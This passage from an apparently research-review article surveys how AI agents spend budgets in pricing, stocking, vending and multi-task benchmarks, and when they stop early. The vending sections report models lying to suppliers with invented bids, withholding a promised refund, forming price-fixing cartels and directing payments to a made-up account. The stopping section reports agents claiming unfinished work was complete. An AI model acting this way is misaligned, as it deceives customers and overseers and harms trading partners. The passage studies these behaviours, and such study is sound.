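An agent can also hold back by repeating a familiar plan instead of trying a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the oldest models in the study, did this often. Only 27 to 46% of its plans were unique, depending on the difficulty, although its instructions stressed thorough exploration. Fish and colleagues considered whether the prompt had failed to make clear how many attempts the model had, or that a bad attempt would not lower its score. They reran the task with a prompt stating that the model had 100 attempts and would be scored on its best plan. The share of unique plans rose from 35 to 52% on the hardest version but fell from 46 to 29% on the middle one. Average scores dropped at all three difficulty levels, though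 the drops were not statistically significant.

Telling the model that bad attempts were harmless did not reliably make it try more new plans. Later reasoning models did try more of them, but across models, trying new plans was not clearly related to scoring well.

### Prices, orders and investments

Fish and colleagues also had models set prices for 100 periods while demand changed steadily or in cycles. Each model's score was its profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of what ideal prices would have earned. With one product, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.8% and GPT-5 scored 88.6%. With ten products, Gemini scored 71.9% and GPT-5 scored 58.9%.

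GPT-5's prices adapted poorly to the changing market, probably because it hadn't noticed the pattern in demand rather than because it was cautious, and it lost profit as a result. In the notes it kept between periods, GPT-5 wrote mostly about small experiments around the current price and mentioned changes in the market less consistently than Gemini 3 Pro Preview did. Gemini often estimated how fast demand was drifting or where it stood in its cycle, and in 10 of the 12 single-product problems its prices closely followed the moving optimum.

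Models make different mistakes in similar tasks. In *LemonadeBench* (2026), where they run a simulated lemonade stand, every model made a profit and the best captured 70% of the theoretical maximum. Some set good prices but managed their stock badly, while others sold large volumes too cheaply. The low prices might reflect caution about unsold lemonade, but they could also result from never trying a higher price.

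We can distinguish between these explanations by looking at how models order stock when demand is uncertain. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows how much customers will want, and unsold units are worthless. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units and the selling price is $10. The best order covers demand with probability (price − cost) / price.

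If each unit costs $2, that probability is 80%, so the shop should order 80 units. On average 32 of them will go unsold, but the expected profit is $320, compared with $275 from ordering 50. If each unit costs $8, the shop should order only 20, for an expected profit of $20. Ordering 50 would lose $25 on average. A risk-averse buyer would order fewer than 80 units in the first case and fewer than 20 in the second.

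*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), by contrast, found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model tended to order too little when margins were high and too much when margins were low, as people did in earlier experiments, although GPT-4o came close to the best orders. Risk aversion could explain the small orders but not the large ones, while a pull towards average demand explains both.

Investment results are similarly mixed. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER, a framework for testing trading strategies on historical data, and used it to test strategies run by language models on more than 100 stocks over two decades. The strategies were too conservative in rising markets, where they earned less than simply holding the shares, and too aggressive in falling markets, where they lost heavily. Consistent caution would have reduced the losses in falling markets, so the strategies seem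 instead to have misidentified which kind of market they were in.

### The shopkeeper that turned down $100

The best-known case of an agent passing up an easy profit happened in a real shop. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a customer who offered the agent, nicknamed Claudius, $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

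Some of the agent's instructions did encourage caution. In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, Willison quotes a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a request not to order much more than the machine and storeroom could hold. The warning justifies keeping some cash, since a bankrupt shop earns nothing later. But a six-pack takes up little space, and the shop could have lost at most about $15 plus delivery. Anthropic had also told the agent that it could stock unusual items.

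Claudius was not cautious in general. When employees became enthusiastic about tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Futurism reports that one fire sale of the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in a day. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

If Claudius didn't compare price with cost, that would explain why it both refused an offer with an $85 margin and sold the cubes at a loss. Its reply about inventory also suggests that it mistook the offer for a suggestion about what to stock. This remains a guess, since the offer happened only once. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributed most of the shop's failures to limited tools and a lack of support, and thought that better instructions or customer-management software might help.

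Anthropic's December update to *Project Vend* (2025), which introduced the project's second phase, reported that models had improved considerably since the first. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year of the original shop. Agents in other real shops still spent recklessly. According to Futurism, two agents running a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000 ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

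### A simulated year of vending

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summarizes a benchmark by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent has to manage stock and prices while coping with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

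No reported score comes close. The first three results below are from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The fourth, a record at the time, is from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026).

| Model | Final balance | Share of the $63,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 8.7% |
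| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 17.7% |

The final balance alone doesn't show whether an agent held back out of caution. An agent can end the year with the same low balance because it stocked too little, missing sales and leaving cash idle, or because it sold plenty but overpaid its suppliers and kept little of the revenue. Telling these cases apart would require daily records of cash, stock and missed sales.

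Reluctance to act is an unlikely explanation. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, and several models took this literally. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then withheld it because "every dollar matters". Claude Opus 5 invented competing bids to get better terms from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier in the same way, and in the company's other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These cases don't rule out financial caution, since an agent can be ruthless in negotiations and still order too little stock.

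Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have lost money through restraint. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors, showed none of their deception or power-seeking, and earned less. A summary, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), describes the model as "scared of getting caught". But refusing to cheat is different from leaving a margin or avoiding risk, and it may not account for most of the lost money. Another possible cause is weak robustness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic's system card lists among the model's failings, according to a post relayed by Backlist, a daily selection of posts about AI. Honest agents can evidently do better, since GPT-5.5 earned far more than Opus 4.8 on this benchmark and also behaved much better than Claude Opus 4.7.

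### Refusing to spend a gift

Reluctance to act would be easiest to see in an agent that has money and permission to spend it but doesn't. Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues offered AI agents a $5 gift to spend. In one setting, each agent had to make the purchase alone, and in the other, researchers were available to help. They recorded a refusal if an agent declined the money and a failure if it accepted but couldn't complete a purchase. They conclude that the agents "understand agency but refuse to exercise it".

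Unlike a low business score, this design separates unwillingness from inability. But a gift comes with no objective. An agent that has no use for $5 loses nothing by declining it and would not benefit from buying something useless. The result is weak evidence about agents that have a clear goal and a budget for reaching it. In most business tests, the agent has both, along with the authority to act. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents that run its seven real vending machines make all the business decisions, including what to stock and how much to charge.

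### Is there a general cautious disposition?

None of these studies isolates a general disposition toward caution. An experiment would need to give the same model the same tasks while separately varying the accuracy of its totals, the penalty for exceeding a limit, the odds of a loss and the permission to act. A model with a general disposition toward caution would leave slack under all these conditions. If the slack disappeared once the model had an exact checker, a safety margin for errors in its totals would be the better explanation.

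The closest comparison comes from a separate part of EconEvals, in which models chose between money now and more money later. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the least patient model that Fish and colleagues tested. Its choices implied a yearly interest rate of 24.8% for a one-month delay, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5. In one of 20 trials, it took $100 immediately over $105 a month later and cited "liquidity preference and risk aversion". Despite this stated aversion to risk, the same model came within half a percent of the best possible result on the hardest procurement task, where the best plan always spends nearly the whole budget.

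## Can models divide one budget among several tasks?

In the procurement task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview spent a budget almost perfectly when software reported the result of every plan. Many agents have the harder job of dividing one budget of money, tokens or actions among several tasks, often before they know how any of them will turn out. They need to know whether another dollar would improve the result of one task, as an agent with a single task does, and also whether that dollar would do more good on a different task.

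### Equal returns at the margin

Suppose an agent has $6 to divide between two tasks, proofreading a report and speeding up a program. Perfect proofreading is worth 50 points, and each dollar gains 80% of the points still missing. A perfect speed-up is worth 100 points, but each dollar gains only 20% of the points still missing.

| Dollar spent on the task | Points added by proofreading | Points added by speeding up the program |
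|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 3rd | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| 4th | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| 5th | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 6th | 0.0 | 6.6 |

In whole dollars, the best split is $1 for proofreading and $5 for the program, which earns 107.2 points. An equal split also uses the whole budget but earns only 98.4. The second and third dollars spent on proofreading add 9.6 points, but would have added 18.4 if spent on the program.

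If the agent can divide the budget to the cent, the best split is about $1.43 and $4.57, for 108.9 points. One more cent would then add about 0.08 points to either task. This is the *equal-marginal-return rule*, which the first section described for the phases of an agent's work. If fᵢ(x) is the value of spending x on task i, the rule is f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = λ, where λ is the budget's shadow price. A task should get nothing if even its first cent would add less than λ. With less than about 80 cents in total, the agent should spend all of it on proofreading.

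A bad split can misallocate money and also leave some of it unspent. Suppose the harness caps each task at $3, and the agent finishes proofreading after $1.43 because it finds nothing more to correct. The other $1.57 stays unused, although it could have gone toward the program.

The rule assumes that returns diminish smoothly, but on many tasks they don't. An agent that stops after 2,000 tokens on a maths problem that takes 3,000 to solve gets no credit. Dividing a budget among such problems is a knapsack problem in which each item's weight is the number of tokens it needs, except that the agent has to guess the weights.

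### A coding pipeline with fixed shares

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen measured what happens when a model divides money among the phases of a coding job. Their pipeline plans a solution, breaks the plan into subtasks, writes the code, and refines it through repeated review. GPT-4o did the refining and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the rest. For each of 150 programming problems, the pipeline's budget was half its average spending without a limit, and each phase had a cap fixed before work began.

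In one version, GPT-4o chose the caps directly. It gave about 25% of the budget to writing code and 50% to refinement, regardless of the problem's difficulty or the size of the budget. The subtask and coding phases could use only 40 to 55% of their caps, and 30.2% of the whole budget went unspent. Refinement could probably have used some of that money, because the pipeline spent 71% there when it had no limit.

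Their own method, ZEBRA, uses an algorithm to divide the budget. GPT-4o estimates each phase's potential quality and how many tokens the phase needs to reach about half of it and 90% of it. A program turns these estimates into curves of the form a(1 − e^(−bx)), the same shape as in the two-task example. It then tries a value of λ, calculates how many tokens each phase would get at that value, and adjusts λ until the total matches the budget.

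With these caps, the pipeline kept 94.4% of the quality it reaches without a limit, compared with 88.1% for the direct split. Refinement received 30 to 45% of the spending on easy problems and 60 to 66% on harder ones. ZEBRA still left 20.1% of the budget unspent because it also sets the caps in advance, and its estimate of what a phase will use can be wrong.

GPT-4o's estimates were more useful than its decisions. When it received the same curves and had to choose the split itself, it scored more than 4 points (out of 100) below ZEBRA, no better than when it chose without the curves. Telling it to reason step by step didn't help either. A much simpler rule, dividing the budget in proportion to what each phase spends when there is no limit, closed about 70% of the gap between GPT-4o's own split and ZEBRA's. Most of the loss therefore came from ignoring that refinement takes most of the money.

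An equal split did worse than GPT-4o's own split on this pipeline but did as well as ZEBRA on a question-answering pipeline with three phases, so no fixed set of shares suits both. On the question-answering pipeline, the equal split and ZEBRA both beat the direct split, which put about 67% of the money into a quick first answer and only 11% into combining that answer with the evidence.

At half budget, producing ZEBRA's estimates cost about a third as much as the budget itself, and the main comparison excludes this cost. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen included it, ZEBRA kept its lead at 80% of normal spending, but its lead on the question-answering pipeline at half budget was no longer statistically significant. The GPT-4o family dates from 2024, and newer models might choose better caps. However, ZEBRA still beat the direct split when Hamri and Talgam-Cohen replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Pro,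 a 2026 model, as the budget planner.

### Six problems and one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on contests of six problems: three easy, two medium and one hard. A problem's difficulty is based on how much text three reference models write to solve it. The model sees all six at once, without difficulty labels, and can attempt them in any order. There are 50 contests each in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning puzzles.

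Without tools, the budget is a number of tokens. With tools, the model works in a computer terminal and the budget is a number of actions, such as compiling a program or running a calculation. Reading files and writing down answers don't count. Some models use far more tokens or actions than others, so Wang and colleagues first measured how many each model used on the contests without a limit, then set its budget at 20% or 80% of that amount.

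Wang and colleagues also gave the models each problem on its own, at five budget levels with five attempts per level, to estimate the success rate at each level. A program then used those rates to find the division of the contest budget with the highest expected number of solved problems. Each of the six problems can receive one of the five levels or nothing, which makes 46,656 possible divisions, few enough to check them all. They call the best division the *oracle*. The table shows the average number of problems solved per contest across the three subjects, with the model's own result first and the oracle's second.

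| Model | No tools, 20% budget | No tools, 80% budget | Tools, 20% budget | Tools, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
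| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

In the 72 comparisons within individual subjects, the oracle did better in 71 and tied in one. In the tie, Claude Opus 4.8 had a single action for six maths problems, so it could not divide its budget.

Part of the loss occurred because models without tools tended to spend their tokens on the problems in the order they appeared. Wang and colleagues had randomized that order, so a problem's position carried no information about its difficulty. At the 20% budget, models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with an even share of 16.7%. At both budgets, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first.

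The length of the prompt explains little of this. In a separate test, the prompt contained all six problems, but Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to solve only one and had ample budget. Their success rate was on average only 1.1 percentage points lower than when the prompt contained that problem alone.

### From spending elsewhere to stopping early

Ten annotators read the contest runs and looked for the main reason a model missed a problem the oracle would have given part of the budget. With tools and a 20% budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was that they had used the budget on other problems. This accounted for 42% of such misses for GLM-5.2, 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3.

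At the 80% budget, four models missed problems most often because they made partial progress and then moved on without submitting an answer. This accounted for 38% of the misses for both GLM-5.2 and Hy-3, 55% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Unlike the others, Qwen3.7-Max most often missed problems because it reached them too late, and this was true at both budgets.

The size of the budgets probably explains the change. At 20%, most models had two or three actions for a mathematics or puzzle contest, so one hard problem could use up the whole budget. At 80%, they had between 6 and 13 actions, and up to 32 in programming, so running out was less of a risk and the result depended more on how long the model stayed with each problem.

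In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat, an additional model in the study, spent all ten of its actions on a single easy problem. It wrote a program, rewrote it, repaired compilation errors and finally ran a test, but the program was still wrong. The model scored zero, while the oracle would have solved four other problems with eight actions. Each repair was a reasonable response to the latest error, but the model never compared the value of another repair with the value of working on a different problem.

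In a puzzle contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to build a palindrome from 68 letters. It noted that its answer did not use all of them, went on to the other problems, and then submitted the faulty answer with one action left. (The run tested a rule that had forced it to move on earlier, but by that point it was free to return.)

Wang and colleagues take both kinds of failure as evidence of poor allocation, because the models had already solved the missed problems individually without exceeding the budget in total. But some of the misses must be bad luck. The oracle may allocate budget to a problem that the model solves in only two out of five attempts when working on it alone, and the model will then miss it three times in five even with the right budget. The oracle's score accounts for this by counting such a problem as 0.4 of a success, but a single missed problem does not show that the model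 divided its budget badly.

### How much of the gap is hindsight?

The oracle divides the budget using how much each problem requires, which no agent could know in advance. It also uses the most favorable of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model solves a problem half of the time at each of three budget levels that fit within the total. With five attempts per level, the highest of the three observed success rates will average about 68%, and the oracle would use that figure. If all six problems in a contest were like this, the oracle would overstate the expected number of solved problems by 1.1, which is close to the average gap of 1.16 without tools.

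The error is smaller for problems that a model almost always or almost never solves, so it cannot explain the whole gap. But even a model that divided its budget as well as possible would usually score below this oracle. The count of 71 out of 72 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the size of the gaps matters more. Wang and colleagues call the oracle a diagnostic, not a level that a model could be sure of reaching.

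A few of the comparisons are also too extreme to show much about allocation. At the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles, about six per answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also ran with reasoning switched off, which is not how people would normally use them on hard problems.

Better evidence comes from a rule that an agent could actually follow. Wang and colleagues required three models to spend one action on every problem before spending a second action on any of them. The rule uses no knowledge of the answers, the difficulty or the success rates. These are the results on the programming contests with a 20% budget:

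| Model | Own division | One action on each problem first | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

The rule closed about two-thirds of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap, roughly half of GLM-5.2's and just over a quarter of Hy-3's, so at least that much of each gap does not depend on hindsight.

The rule was less reliable in the other subjects. It lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04 and Hy-3's puzzle score from 1.22 to 0.48. A second version, which also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer, gave mixed results too. Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A failed compilation or test shows which program needs more work, while a brief attempt at a maths problem reveals little about whether more effort would help.

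### Plans made before any work

A model in these contests can change its plan as it goes, but in *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026), each model had to commit to a plan before starting. It received about 30 problems and half the tokens it had used to solve them one at a time. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each.

They scored every plan in two ways, using the recorded solutions and the number of tokens each one took. Under advisory scoring, each problem uses as many tokens as its recorded solution did, and only the total budget matters. Under enforced scoring, a problem counts only if its allowance covers the recorded solution, and the whole allowance is used up either way. If a solution took 3,000 tokens and the plan allowed 2,500, the model loses both the point and the 2,500 tokens.

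Al Nazi and Roy Dipta measure efficiency on a scale where 0 is the average result of attempting the problems in random order and 1 is the best possible result. Across 20 models in 30 configurations and four sets of problems, the average was 0.10 when allowances were advisory and −0.60 when they were enforced. The same plans missed about half of the achievable value in the advisory case and nearly nine-tenths in the enforced case. The models were barely better than chance at choosing and ordering problems, and much worse at deciding how much of the budget each one needed.

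Al Nazi and Roy Dipta recovered 89% of the difference between the two scores by changing only the allowances. They kept each model's choice of problems, its order and the total budget, and set each allowance to the problem's recorded usage plus 20%. Giving every chosen problem an equal share recovered 57%, and it doesn't require knowing how much each problem uses.

In another test, the sets contained only problems that the model had already solved, yet efficiency was negative in 66 of the 71 sets with valid plans, so a lack of ability does not explain these failures. Even when the budget was large enough to cover the recorded token use of every problem, the plans missed 82% of the achievable value when the allowances were binding, compared with 29% when they were not.

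The penalties for error are as unequal here as they were for the overloaded van, but they call for a different kind of caution. A model that allots a problem 10% more tokens than it needs wastes a few tokens, while one that allots 10% too few fails the problem. A careful planner would therefore attempt fewer problems and give each one a margin.

Enforced scoring is harsh in two respects. First, it compares each allowance with one recorded solution, but a model that knew it had only 2,500 tokens might have reasoned more briefly and still finished. Second, the random order used as the zero point is not subject to binding allowances, so a score below zero does not mean that random allowances would have done better. The results apply most directly to systems that fix a cap for each subtask in advance, as the coding pipeline did.

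### Choosing which experiments to run

Newer models do much better when they divide a budget among experiments that serve a single goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, kept the same throughout, writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for training AI models, so time spent on one idea is unavailable for the others.

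Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two of them attempted each problem with the same budget and coding agent, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. A model's *compute multiplier* is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2.

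Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It would therefore match the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

Progress between model generations explains only part of the contrast with the six-problem contests. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both studies. It fell short of the oracle in 11 of its 12 contest comparisons, but its multiplier on the research problems was 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best experts. It used its highest reasoning setting on the research problems and had reasoning switched off in the contests. The standards also differ, because the oracle had hindsight and the experts did not.

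Feedback may also matter. On the research problems, a model gets a score after each experiment and can use it to judge whether the idea deserves more time, much as it can use a failed test in programming. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, but the multiplier for Claude Opus 4.5, released ten months earlier, fell by a similar proportion.

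The multiplier counts only processor time, and the models could think as long as they liked within a 120-hour limit. Some of their efficiency may therefore come from thinking longer to save processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. The models were still far cheaper than people. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

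Even strong models divided the hours imperfectly. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. The best experts first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. In the protein campaigns, DeepSeek V3.1 made the opposite mistake and used nearly all its measurements on repeats. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway, which left fewer hours for other ideas.

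Every run continued until the 40-hour budget was gone, so these results don't show whether a model would have chosen to use all of it. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of Fable 5.1's improved their result after the 30th hour.

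## Why do agents stop while time remains?

The agents on Jaffe and Sherburn's research problems worked until their 40 hours of processor time ran out. Agents that are allowed to end their own runs often stop much sooner. In records of long runs, they usually stop just after handing in a piece of work, whether or not it improved their score. This suggests that a lack of progress may not be the main reason they stop.

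### Runs with a grade at every stage

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) collects 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or choosing training data for a language model. The agent starts each task with a working but deliberately poor version and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Across 17 models, persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. Some models stopped after little exploration, while others used all their time and still had no valid solution.

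That comparison mixes persistence with ability, since stronger models may also happen to work longer. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing runs of the same model. They ran seven models on the AutoLab tasks, three times per task, and kept the 665 runs with complete records. They added 1,517 public runs from FrontierSWE, a benchmark on which nine models had up to 20 hours for each of 34 software engineering tasks. On both benchmarks only an agent's best version counts, but the intermediate versions have grades too. (For FrontierSWE, the full sequence of grades exists for 724 runs, and most of the results rest on those.)

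On AutoLab, agents ended 66% of runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the time budget. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs and typically used 21% of the time, while GLM-5.2 ended only 38% and typically used all of it. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour cap, at a median of 53% of the allowed time. The FrontierSWE records don't include the reason a run ended, but 98.5% of the early endings came soon after a graded submission, which is consistent with agents deliberately handing in their work.

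Early stopping may be less common in the newest models. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all of its time on OWE-Bench, although that benchmark used different tasks and a different harness.

### Stops that follow a delivery

Zheng and colleagues ask whether a run is more likely to stop in the next three minutes if it has just submitted a new version or if it is in the middle of an experiment. They compare runs of the same model on the same task after the same elapsed time, for example 40 minutes into a two-hour task, so none of these factors can explain a difference.

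Agents were less likely to stop the longer they had gone without a new best score. Each time that period doubled, the odds of stopping fell by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. The odds would have risen if agents stopped because they were no longer making progress.

Success did not trigger the stops either. Once Zheng and colleagues took into account how recently each run had submitted anything at all, recent improvement no longer predicted a stop, but recent submission did. The last submission before a stop was a new best in only 26% of cases on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. The current score had no detectable effect in the main analysis. (In a separate check on FrontierSWE, a submission that overtook the median final score of other models made a stop in the next step about 7 percentage points more likely.)

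The timing does not prove that delivering work causes the agent to stop, because an agent that has already decided to finish would tidy up and submit first. On AutoLab, the agent stopped soon after 31% of the versions it labeled as final clean-up, but after only 5% of the others. Either way, the decision to finish did not depend on whether the run was still improving.

The agents' closing messages fit this reading. On AutoLab, agents claimed that the work was complete in 86.7% of the stops. Only 3.4% of the messages mentioned the time, and agents checked the clock in only about one run in ten. In roughly a quarter of the messages, agents claimed that the solution had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. These claims were somewhat informative, since another run of the same model later overtook 24% of the runs that ended with one, compared with 46% of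 the runs in which the agent claimed only that the work was complete.

About 11% of the stops were unintended. The agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a command as ordinary text so that it didn't run, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Other runs of the same model on the same task overtook about two-thirds of these stopped runs.

To estimate what the agents gave up, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with sibling runs that were still working and had scores within 5 points of it at that moment, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the deadline, these siblings had gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

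Agents may continue when they have a promising idea and stop when they have none, in which case the siblings' gains would overstate what the stopped runs could have achieved. Zheng and colleagues repeated the AutoLab comparison with siblings that had gone a similar time without improving, or had made similar recent gains. The estimates ranged from 4.7 to 8.4 points. This rules out differences visible in the scores as the explanation, but the agents may still have differed in what they had left to try.

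### Why a stalled run may have the most to gain

A harness could decide when to stop instead of the agent. It could use a rule from machine learning, where engineers often end a training run after a fixed period without improvement. Engineers call the length of that period the patience.

Two runs by a GLM model on one AutoLab task show the weakness of a patience rule. At 35% of the budget, both had gone about a tenth of the budget without a new best score, so the rule would have treated them the same. But the run at 65 points gained another 22.7 before it ended, while the run at 91 gained 1.0.

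The longer a run went without a new best, the less likely it was to find one in the next step. Each doubling of this dry spell cut the odds by 26% on FrontierSWE and by about 8% on AutoLab, though the AutoLab effect was not clearly distinguishable from zero. The dry spell had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement, which depended on how far the run was below what other runs reached. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

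Part of this pattern may reflect the limits of the scale, since a run at 95 points cannot gain 20. But the pattern also held, more weakly, among runs well away from both ends.

Applying the stopping model from the first section to these findings gives a rule for when to continue. Another step is worthwhile if π × μ is greater than the step's cost c, where π is the chance of a new best result and μ is the average size of the improvement. π falls the longer the agent goes without an improvement and as the run gets older, while μ depends on headroom.

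Suppose each step deducts 1 point and the average improvement is half of the headroom. Suppose also that the chance of a new best is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after many steps without one.

| Headroom | State of the run | Chance of a new best | Average jump | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | just improved | 20% | 2 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 4 | stalled | 10% | 2 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
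| 15 | just improved | 20% | 7.5 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| 15 | stalled | 10% | 7.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 30 | just improved | 20% | 15 | 3.00 | +2.00 |
| 30 | stalled | 10% | 15 | 1.50 | +0.50 |

The break-even headroom is 10 points for a run that has just improved (0.20 × 5 = 1) and 20 points for a stalled one (0.10 × 10 = 1). Below 10 points, the agent should stop even if the run has just improved, because no later step will be worth taking either. Headroom can't grow, since the best score never falls, and the chance of a new best is highest just after an improvement.

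With more than 20 points of headroom, the agent should continue even through a long dry spell. A dry spell can change the decision only when headroom is between 10 and 20 points, and the model has no simple rule for that range. For the stalled run with 15 points of headroom, the next step alone loses a quarter of a point on average. But a small improvement would restore the 20% chance and leave enough headroom to make further steps worthwhile, so continuing might still be right.

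A patience rule loses the most when it stops the runs that are furthest behind. Ending the stalled run gives up at least half a point on the next step alone if the run has 30 points of headroom, and at least 1.5 points if it has 50. An agent that stops whenever it has submitted something makes the same mistake, because having a submission doesn't indicate how much headroom remains.

Zheng and colleagues estimated that, at a typical cost of time, a dry spell would not change the decision at 80% of the steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE. Headroom, however, is harder for an agent to observe because measuring it requires a reference level from other runs, which an agent on a new task usually doesn't have.

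### Restarting after a quit

When an agent quits early, a harness can start a new run with the remaining time and keep the better result. Zheng and colleagues tested this rule by combining recorded runs, without running any more agents. Suppose one run quit a two-hour task after 40 minutes with 60 points, and another run of the same model had 75 points after 80 minutes. A harness that restarted when the first run quit would have finished with 75 points. Averaging over many such combinations gives the rule's expected score.

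Restarting after an agent quit added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same declared budget. The models that left the most time unused gained the most, including 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AutoLab. These gains required more running time, since the new attempts used time the first agent had left, about a quarter of a task's budget on AutoLab and a fifth on FrontierSWE.

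A fairer comparison gives every rule the same amount of working time. On AutoLab, restarting after a quit did about as well as the best way of splitting that time into attempts of fixed length. On FrontierSWE, it did 9.6 points better. Restarting is also more practical because nobody has to choose the length of the attempts in advance.

Zheng and colleagues found that restarting stalled runs lowered scores. Compared with restarting only when the agent quit, also restarting any run that had gone a fifth of the budget without a new best lowered the score by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A fresh run has to rebuild what the stalled one had already worked out. Even after an AutoLab run had gone 30% of the budget without improvement, continuing it scored 6.2 points higher than replacing it.

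They also tested a controller that ends runs according to headroom, measured against other models' runs on the same task. Using half a task budget on average, it beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. The controller gained less than half as much when it instead used how long a run had gone without improvement. The headroom version helped most with models that keep working after they stop making progress, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gained 14.2 points on AutoLab. It did little for models that quit early, so the two rules correct opposite habits.

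These replays have several limits:

- They assume that an agent told it has 80 minutes left works just as it did when it had two hours. Agents rarely looked at the clock, which makes this plausible, but a stated deadline could still change their behavior.
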